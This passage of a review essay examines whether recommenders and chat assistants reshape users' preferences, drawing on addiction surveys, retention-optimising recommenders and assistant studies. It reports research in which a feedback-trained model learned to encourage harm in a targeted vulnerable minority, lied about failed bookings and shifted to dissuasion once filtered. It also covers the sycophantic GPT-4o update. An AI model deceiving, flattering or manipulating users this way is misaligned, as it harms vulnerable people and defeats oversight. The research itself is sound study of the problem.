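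The survey partly supports this objection. Of the 276 people who called themselves addicted, 78 fell short of the threshold on the scale. But 160 of the 358 people who reached the threshold did not call themselves addicted, so by the scale's standard, more people missed a problem than wrongly believed they had one. (Yang and colleagues report that 187 people were in both groups, but their other totals imply 198, the number used here.)

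The scale itself may count too many people as addicted. Four answers of 3, the midpoint, are enough to qualify. Only the conflict question, one of six, is about damage to the rest of a person's life, so someone can qualify without reporting any. No clinician examined the participants. The 27% is therefore better understood as the share of people who reported several signs of addiction, or felt addicted, than as the share with a disorder.

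The experiment by Allcott and colleagues avoids the problem of labels because it measured what people did when they could limit their own use, rather than how they described their behaviour. It also suggests that habits deserve attention even when they fall short of addiction. If people overlook how today's use increases tomorrow's, they can drift into using an app more than they would have chosen, and a system that encourages this has changed its users.

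### Reinforcement and fatigue in short-video logs

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, look for addiction in logs without asking users anything. In the economic theory they start from, past consumption builds up a stock:

S_(t+1) = (1 − δ) S_t + C_t

S_t is the stock at time t, C_t is consumption, and δ is the share of the stock that fades in each period. The stock makes further consumption more rewarding (reinforcement), but it also lowers how good the person feels overall, so she needs more to feel the same (tolerance).

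Xu and colleagues apply this to single viewing sessions with the equation

utility = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is a discounted total of earlier watching in the session. If w is positive, earlier watching makes the current video more rewarding, which they interpret as addiction. They found a positive w in two sets of short-video logs, one from 10,000 volunteers and one from 1,411 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Utility rose for an average of 6.7 minutes in the first set and 4.9 in the second, and then declined as people tired. In logs from the shopping site Taobao, the curve was almost flat.

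The pattern is evidence about how sessions develop, but calling it addiction goes too far. Logs contain no measure of utility, so Xu and colleagues estimate it by adding a predicted chance of a click to the fraction of the video watched. Someone absorbed in a good lecture series could produce the same curve. The fraction watched also depends directly on watching time, which appears on the other side of the equation, so part of the relationship comes from how the measure is defined. This could explain some of the contrast with shopping, since people do not watch products as they watch videos. The stock returns to zero whenever someone stops for more than an hour, so the model cannot represent a craving that brings them back the next day.

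Xu and colleagues also trained a language model to imitate these users and showed it the same videos in a more varied order. The peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. This suggests that variety could interrupt long sessions, but they used the same equation to train the simulated users and to measure their addiction, so the result needs to be tested on people.

The paper ends by suggesting that platforms could use the same findings to keep adult users coming back without tiring them out.

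### Training a system to bring people back sooner

Some recommenders already learn from how quickly people return. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, include a reward equal to a constant divided by the time between two visits, because they reason that satisfied users come back more often. A return after four and a half hours therefore earns twice as much as one after nine, which is roughly how return times differ between the TikTok users with the most signs of addiction and those with the fewest.

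Kuaishou has put a related objective into practice. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that adjusts the weights on eight predictions, such as watch time, likes and comments, largely to shorten the time until a user next opens the app. In a live randomised experiment comparing it with the platform's earlier tuning method, people opened the app about 0.45% more often after 100 days, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Kuaishou then launched the system across the whole app.

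*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a method at Pinterest that ranks items partly by the predicted probability that a user will save and return to them. Saving something to use later is more deliberate than opening an app, so this may be a better sign of value. *SaFRO* (2026) compares ranking methods for search on Kuaishou partly by the predicted probability that users will return the next day.

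None of these papers shows that the systems made anyone's use compulsive. But a reward for early return gives a system an incentive to change its users, because the reward is the same whether someone wanted to make the visit or tried to avoid it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that an operator trying to maximise daily users could succeed by making every session so gratifying that people keep returning on impulse.

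To check whether rewarding quick returns causes compulsive use, an operator could randomly assign new users to a feed trained with that reward or to one trained without it, and after some months offer everyone the same tool for limiting their own use. Suppose people with the first feed open the app 12 times a day and the others 10 times. If 30% of the first group set limits below their current use, compared with 20% of the second, the reward has probably produced visits that people would rather not make. Equal shares would be more reassuring but not conclusive, because people who are unaware of a self-control problem will not set a limit to deal with it.

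## Do users of chat assistants show the same signs?

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model trained to answer its users. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, then use reinforcement learning to make high-reward replies more likely. Part of the reward can come from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. These ratings play the same role for an assistant as clicks do for a recommender. They are easy to collect in large numbers, and they record what a user thought of a reply when she read it, before she had acted on it.

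An assistant has more scope to influence people than a recommender, though, because it writes its own responses instead of choosing from existing items, and it can keep adjusting them to one person as a conversation goes on. It may also have more personal information than a news site's record of which stories a reader clicked, such as three pages she wrote about her divorce.

### Manipulation aimed at a small minority

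In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what an assistant learns when trained directly on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and these users rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and used the new version in the next round.

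They used four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them within a few rounds:

- Some users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- Others asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed, which they could not see. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether they should book at all.
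- A third set were unsure whether to try something harmful. In the simulation, those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more of them went ahead.
- Users who asked about politics got strong agreement, however extreme their views.

The model tried to get better ratings from the undecided users, and from some of those trying to book, by influencing their decisions. The therapy and politics users already had the desires and opinions that the model learned to flatter. Their conversations ended after one reply, so the experiment could not show whether flattery strengthened those desires and opinions.

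Not everyone seeking therapy rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which most users rated sound advice highly and only 2% were susceptible to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and to treat nearly everyone else appropriately. It identified the 2% from their background descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

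This kind of targeting is harder when paid annotators give the ratings, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation they rate.

Standard safeguards did not work well. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the truth). Adding conventional safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. When another language model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant in the booking conversations stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking people out of booking, for example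 by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The users were simulated, and the researchers decided how they would rate each kind of reply, so the experiment can't show how many real users would reward harmful encouragement. It does show that there need not be many of them. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse.

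### Looking beyond the average

Suppose an assistant encourages 4% of the harmful plans that users mention. A new version encourages 54% of those mentioned by the most vulnerable 2% of users, and treats everyone else as before. The overall rate rises from 4% to 5%, just as it would if the rate had risen by one point for every user. An operator who tracks only the average cannot distinguish the two cases.

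Reading a random sample is not much better. Among 200 conversations about harmful plans, about four would come from vulnerable users, and the assistant would have encouraged two of them. It would also have encouraged about eight of the other 196 users, so the two vulnerable ones would be easy to overlook.

The operator can break results down by subgroup, such as teenagers, the heaviest users, or people who mention a crisis. With many subgroups, some will show a statistically significant effect by chance, so she should confirm any finding in a fresh sample. The breakdown also won't help unless one of her categories matches the vulnerable group.

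If she can't guess who is vulnerable, she can look at the people who changed most. Say that 1% of users in a holdback at least double their daily use over three months, compared with 3% of those with the new version. The typical user may not have changed at all, but the new version has had a large effect on about 2% of people. She can then find out what those people have in common and whether they are glad of the change.

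The groups that worry developers can be much smaller than 2%. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports an estimate OpenAI made after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025. About 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimate has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of them had these signs because of ChatGPT.

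### The GPT-4o update that users preferred

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping it in check. One of these changes was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

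OpenAI saw no warning in its user data before the release. In a randomised test on a small share of users, ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that they liked the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's replies to those of other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily. But some staff who tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off, and a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users' response.

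OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to roll the update back. Both the ratings and the return rate had favoured the version it withdrew, so the return rate had not acted as a check on the ratings. This casts some doubt on the hope, discussed in the previous section, that return is a better guide to value than momentary engagement.

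The process also resembles the outer loops that revealed hidden incentives in the unit tests. Engineers built many versions of the model, narrowed them down with intelligence and safety tests, and then chose among a handful partly by whether users came back. A version that gave users a reason to return could be chosen even if nothing in its training rewarded bringing them back.

The episode is good evidence that user ratings can favour sycophancy in a deployed assistant. It is much weaker evidence that users changed, since the update was live for only a few days. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the version that replaced it was also sycophantic. That version remained the default for longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases show how serious the possible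 harm is, but without a comparison group they can't show how often an assistant causes a crisis.

### How developers have used these signals since

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for the model's sycophancy and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it added in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. But it also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

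Commercial pressure soon made it more important that users came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer new model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a later memo. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on preferences from side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. According to the passage ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

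The evidence for 2026 is less specific. In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of them researchers at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central role in training assistants. Developers now combine it with artificial examples generated from written principles. None of these accounts shows how much users' ratings count in training ChatGPT today.

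When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly 100,000 people. Some of them protested strongly, partly because they found its successor cold. Their attachment would hardly show in an average across all users. It also doesn't prove that the model had harmed them, because people also protest when they lose something good.

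### Wanting more while liking less

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more strongly while enjoying it less. Ratings after a conversation mostly measure liking, so a study of dependence has to measure wanting separately.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a randomised trial with 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person talked with an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one model by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The warmest versions used humour, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user as a friend might. The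 coldest were formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or government policy.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen, and people had grown to like the cold ones more. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations would have greatly overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth.

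Wanting followed a different course. People who used the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average. Sadness grew over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with warmer models, but mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. By the end, those who had used warm versions were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for how keen they had been at the start. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Meanwhile, people's sense that the assistant understood them declined.

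Warmth improved people's mood a little straight after a conversation, but after four weeks it had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship were all highest with the moderately warm version. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than that version, and that models were getting warmer each year.

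Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four categories by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23.0%, wanting had risen while liking had fallen, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. That figure means little alone, because people whose answers merely fluctuated would also fall into one of the four categories. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern, which implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%. Among people who had a warm version and also discussed personal matters, about one more showed it for every 11. The evidence is fairly weak for the first difference (P = 0.025 in a one-sided test) and stronger for the second (P = 0.002).

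This trial provides the best evidence in this section that an assistant can change its users. It randomly assigned the assistant's behaviour, and people's attitudes changed, not just their use of one product. Those given warm versions became somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious. But the researchers measured these attitudes at the end of the four weeks, so the changes may have faded afterwards. They also could not observe compulsive return, because everyone had a scheduled conversation each weekday.

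In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the amount of time participants spent using ChatGPT could vary. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI describes these links as correlations, and the causation could be reversed, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often.

### High ratings for conversations that weaken judgement

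Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales: distorting the user's view of reality, making moral judgements for them, and making important decisions for them.

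Severe cases were rare. The most common type, with severe potential to distort users' view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, the assistant repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In other severe cases, which had the potential to distort users' actions, the assistant wrote their romantic messages word for word, and they appeared to send them as written.

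The rate again varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An operator could therefore lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers. Personal advice is also common on other assistants. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations ask for life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal OpenAI document obtained by the New York Times and summarised in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026).

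In a separate set of conversations that people had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. In research described by Platformer, people gave higher ratings to chatbots that endorsed their behaviour. They also trusted these chatbots more and said they were more likely to ask them for advice again. A developer who rewards high ratings therefore risks training an assistant to behave in these ways more often. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

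A user may reasonably want someone else to write a difficult message, so a high rating doesn't prove that she lost anything. But some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, and felt the words were not their own. The researchers found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. They regard these figures as minimums, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

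The share of user-rated conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have begun leaving ratings, which would be covariate shift, or the same people may have come to trust the assistant more, which would be concept shift. They analysed each conversation separately and didn't follow individuals over time, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Their classifier also adds some uncertainty. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

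### Do assistants make people more alike?

A recommender usually fits its choices to each user, but developers mostly train one assistant for everybody, so an assistant that influences people could push them all in the same direction. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could lead a population to settle permanently on false beliefs.

In their mathematical model, an assistant learns from users' beliefs and repeats a combined version back to them. Each user treats this as independent evidence, although it partly consists of her own opinion. She becomes more confident, the assistant learns from her new confidence, and the cycle continues. The group fails to settle on the truth if

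(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the assistant gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the assistant's. With 100 users, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1, however much evidence people gather for themselves. Real people might trust the assistant less, or check its claims elsewhere, and the model leaves out fact-checking.

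Qiu and colleagues looked for early signs in WildChat, a public set of conversations between about 167,000 people and several versions of ChatGPT over a year. They arranged the concepts in the conversations in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch, and defined diversity as

D = 1 − log E / log T

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree. For each pair of concepts that users mention, the researchers find the smallest branch containing both and divide T by the number of concepts in that branch. E is the average over all pairs. If the tree has a million concepts and the smallest branch for every pair has a thousand, E is 1,000 and D is 0.5. D is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

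Qiu and colleagues concentrated on concepts about morality, politics and religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of these models. For the most active 1% of users, the researchers ran the analysis in six ways, allowing for differences between individuals. All six linked new model versions to lower diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers say the evidence partially supports their hypothesis and that they are not certain what caused the drops.

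Even if the new versions did cause the shifts in users' messages, people's beliefs need not have changed. Someone may ask a new version different questions because it is better at some tasks and worse at others. Her later messages also respond to its replies, so if the replies become more uniform, her messages may too. Feeds pose the same problem, since people may behave differently because the feed has changed, even if they have not. A holdback could help if the developer later asked both the users who got the new version and those who did not for their opinions away from the chatbot.

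Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied agents, which are assistants that make choices on a person's behalf. For each of 1,000 people, they first had GPT-4o choose repeatedly between two Facebook pages the person already followed. The agent favoured more popular pages than random picking would, so its choices were less distinctive. The effect was small (0.21 standard deviations), and smaller still (0.08) when the agent had a description of the person. But agents with a description chose from a narrower range of topics.

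In the second experiment, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a list of 150, and agents picked the same number for them. Agents with no information about the person again made much less distinctive choices than the person did, though slightly more varied ones. Agents with a summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations made more distinctive choices than the person did and spread them about as evenly across genres, but their picks were more alike, as measured by the average distance between items. Whether agents make choices more uniform therefore depends on the information they have about the person. Agents that picked one item at a time, instead of all at once, made less distinctive and less varied choices.

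These results describe what agents choose, not how people change when agents choose for them. The experiment came closest to testing an effect on people when it varied the order of the lists. Some participants saw the items in random order, and others saw them in an order chosen by ChatGPT, with or without information about the participant. Participants' own choices were almost equally distinctive and varied in every case. That is no sign of a change in taste, but reordering a list for one session is a very mild influence. Someone whose agent has picked her films for a year will have seen different films, and might by then choose differently herself.

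## How can a harmful shift be told from one that users would endorse?

Nadia and Ruth join the same video site in January. Nadia discovers jazz there and comes to love it. Ruth gets caught up in videos of strangers humiliating one another, which she despises but keeps watching. Each spends 5% of her viewing time on her topic at first and 60% by June. By then, both open the site nine times a day and watch most videos to the end. An analyst with only their logs could not tell which of them was glad about the change.

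Nadia and Ruth differ in what they think of their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are for things, from second-order desires, which are about what to want. Nadia is happy to want jazz, while Ruth wishes she did not want her videos. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because clicks, likes and viewing time reflect those desires poorly. Some of these signals, such as a pause at an eye-catching video, hardly count as decisions.

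Some behaviour can still be informative. Ruth might press a "not interested" button, or delete the app and reinstall it a week later, and Nadia would have no reason to do either. But Ruth might also keep watching, in which case her behaviour might not distinguish her from Nadia.

### Which preferences should count?

An investigator could judge a change by the preferences a person had before it. Ruth would have rejected her change in January, but Nadia might also have rejected hers if she found jazz tedious at the time. Nobody could benefit from acquiring a taste by this standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Charlie, who initially endorses his unhealthy thought patterns. A therapy chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

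Serving a person's earlier preferences can also make them miserable later. In a case the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet but hates being one.

Another standard is the preferences the person would have had without the system, which Carroll and colleagues approximated with a random recommender. This allows for ordinary changes of taste, but whether a shift counts as natural depends on what would have replaced the system. Nadia's new taste is natural if she would otherwise have listened to a jazz station, but a suspect effect of the site if she would have watched television. The natural course can also be bad, and a system that kept someone from drifting into a cult would still count as having distorted his preferences.

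Later preferences are informed by experience, and Nadia's later preferences support her change. But if later approval is the standard, a system can meet it by manipulating people. The 2024 paper describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up truly content, although this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

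Reflective endorsement, or what a person approves of after careful thought, gives the expected answer for both Nadia and Ruth. But a feed can influence the reflection too. Brown accepts that people partly construct their second-order desires, often with other people's advice, and he thinks recommendations can also help. He cites the BBC journalist Ellie House. Netflix recommended her more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, which led her to question her sexuality and realise for herself that she was bisexual.

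The same process can mislead people. Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women. The system chose the content because of where she lives, but she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives. Farah endorses the change on reflection, but her reason is false. Some philosophers would instead ask what she would want if she were fully informed, impartial and calm, but no investigator can put her in that state to find out.

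### Identical numbers, opposite verdicts

The 2024 paper puts standards like these into mathematical form. A person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A reward function R_θ scores the system's actions according to how she would evaluate them in that state. The actions can change θ, so a standard has to specify which state's scores count.

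In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing more at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, doing nothing for three steps totals 30, and showing him conspiracy theories for three steps totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

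In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she is energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the scores can do both.

The paper compares eight rules. Applied to these two cases, with Bob and Diana both starting out uninfluenced, they give the following results:

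| Preferences that count | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Current ones, added up over three or more steps | Influences both |
| Current ones, one step at a time | Leaves both alone |
| Current ones, with any influence on preferences ruled out | Leaves both alone |
| Initial ones | Leaves both alone |
| Final ones | Influences both |
| Those they would have had without the system | Leaves both alone |
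| Those that someone has judged to be correct | Depends on the judgement |
| All the preferences they could come to have | Leaves both alone |

The researchers propose the last rule themselves. It requires that every version of a person the system could produce should do at least as well, by that version's own scores, as with no system:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total score from the point of view of state θ, π is the system's policy, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the designer picks one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making another worse off. This protects every version, but if the versions disagree as strongly as Bob's do, only doing nothing qualifies.

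The paper finds a weakness in each of the eight rules and concludes that designers face a trade-off. They can limit the system to help that every version of a person would agree to, which may mean doing very little, or they can make disputable judgements about which influence is acceptable and risk causing harm. The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would fail with real users. The researchers also note that people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

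Bob and Diana look identical partly because the model leaves a lot out, as the researchers acknowledge. It has no explicit way to represent what someone thinks about being influenced. In practice, an investigator could find out whether Diana had asked for a trainer and whether the videos had deceived Bob.

### Judging the method of influence

An investigator can ask whether the system produced the new preferences by manipulation, rather than whether those preferences are good. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. People usually know when someone is trying to persuade or coerce them, but feel "played" when they discover they have been manipulated. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia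 of Philosophy, 2018) discusses the objection that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure seem manipulative even though they are obvious to their targets.

Hidden influence may not leave a distinctive trace in a log, but an experiment might reveal it. A site could tell a random half of its users how it selects their videos. If they then watched fewer videos of some kind, hiding the selection method had probably helped make those videos effective. The test would miss Ruth if she already knew why the site showed her the videos and watched them anyway.

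The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed another account in 1978, in which manipulation works by deception or by playing on a person's supposed weakness. Exploiting weakness is the easiest kind of manipulation to look for in behaviour, if the investigator also knows what the system showed. Susser and colleagues discuss an internal Facebook document, exposed in 2017, that reportedly described how the company could detect when young people felt "stressed" or "anxious". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at teenagers. If a platform showed a product mainly at such moments, and people bought more of it then, the pattern would appear in the platform's records. It would still need interpreting, because a good counselling service would also try to reach people when they were distressed.

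On a third account, manipulation bypasses reason. The evidence would be choices that change with details that give people no reason to choose differently. For example, patients may be more likely to accept an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Randomised experiments can detect such effects, as the experiments on the order of search results did. But the account is hard to make precise. A definition limited to influence that avoids deliberation altogether excludes guilt trips, while one that covers every non-rational influence includes dressing up for a job interview.

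Many definitions of manipulation also require intent, which is hard to attribute to a recommender. Carroll and colleagues treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate dimensions, so an investigator can study covertness or harm without deciding whether software can have intent.

Evidence of manipulation isn't enough to tell whether the change was bad overall. Susser and colleagues think placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, but accept that the benefits could justify it. Harm can also occur without manipulation. A site could tell Ruth exactly what it was doing, and she might still be unable to stop.

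### Asking people what they want to see

The simplest way to supplement a log is to ask users directly. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports an audit of Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

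Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. The political tweets it chose were also more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so they spent longer on a feed whose political tweets they said they wanted less.

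The researchers then ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Ranking by what people say they want might reinforce their existing views. The small pool of tweets could also explain the result, since it may have contained few civil posts from the other side.

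The audit measured the gap between engagement and stated preference at one time, so it cannot show whether either changed. To study a shift, an operator could ask the same question of users on the current system and of a holdback group kept off it. If users on the current system clicked on more outrage-provoking content but did not want to see more of it than the holdback group did, the extra clicks would be poor evidence that they had developed a new taste they endorsed.

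### Paying to leave alone or together

Survey answers cost nothing, so economists often attach money to them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They used a standard procedure in which a participant's answers can lead to real payments. The table gives the average values among active users for four weeks without each platform:

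| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the participant | Needs $55 in compensation | Needs $47 in compensation |
| The participant, when the other participating students have been asked to do the same for pay | Needs $39 in compensation | Needs $37 in compensation |
| All participating students at once, including the participant | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By their own valuations, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off if their platform had not existed, even though the first row suggests that students benefit from both. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Based on the TikTok averages, a student who quit on her own would be about $79 worse off than if nobody had the app ($55 + $24), so she stays. When asked why they stayed, users most often cited fear of missing out.

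The researchers said they would carry out the joint deactivation only if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university. Participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely valued the platforms even less. When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, the students placed a large positive value on them, which suggests that they weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at phones. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) add in *Product market traps in social media* that the average payment to remove TikTok rises from $24 to $43 when students who don't use it are included.

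These results are strong evidence that people can use something steadily and still wish it did not exist, but not that TikTok changed anyone's tastes. Even a fully rational person with perfect self-control can keep using a platform they wish did not exist because their friends are on it. An operator who found that users wanted a platform gone would still have to work out whether it had changed them or whether they were staying for their friends.

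### Regret and commitment

Regret is more directly relevant to Ruth's case. Anwar and colleagues cite qualitative research in which people regretted time they had spent on content platforms. YouTube users, for example, described being "sucked down a rabbit hole" of videos they considered mediocre. Such studies show that regret occurs, but not how common it is. People may also regret an evening of videos because they slept badly afterwards, even if they still like what they watched.

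Commitments are better evidence because people make them in advance and give something up. Brown reports that in the experiment described earlier, when people could limit their own screen time, use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. To find out which content people want to avoid, an operator could let them block a topic for a month. Ruth might well block the humiliation videos, while Nadia would have no reason to block jazz. If people with the current recommender blocked a topic more often than a holdback group did, that would link the unwanted viewing to the recommender.

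### The case for trusting choices

A defender of revealed preference, the view that choices show what people want, would put little weight on surveys. Someone can tell a survey that she wants documentaries without giving anything up, but when she picks a comedy, she gives up the documentary. One of the researchers behind the temptation model ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. A service that acted on such requests would send people films they never watch. Survey answers also depend on the wording and on what people think is respectable. Ruth may say she despises her videos because her friends despise them. The Twitter re-ranking also showed that stated preferences aren't necessarily nobler than clicks. Participants in the screen-time experiment kept 84% of their screen time even when they had a tool to limit it.

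The defender would add that outsiders should not rank other people's tastes. Users know things about their own lives that an analyst does not, and they live with the consequences. In the 1920s, many respectable people would have said that Nadia was the one who needed help. A platform or government that had the power to decide which desires were authentic could use that power against any taste it disliked.

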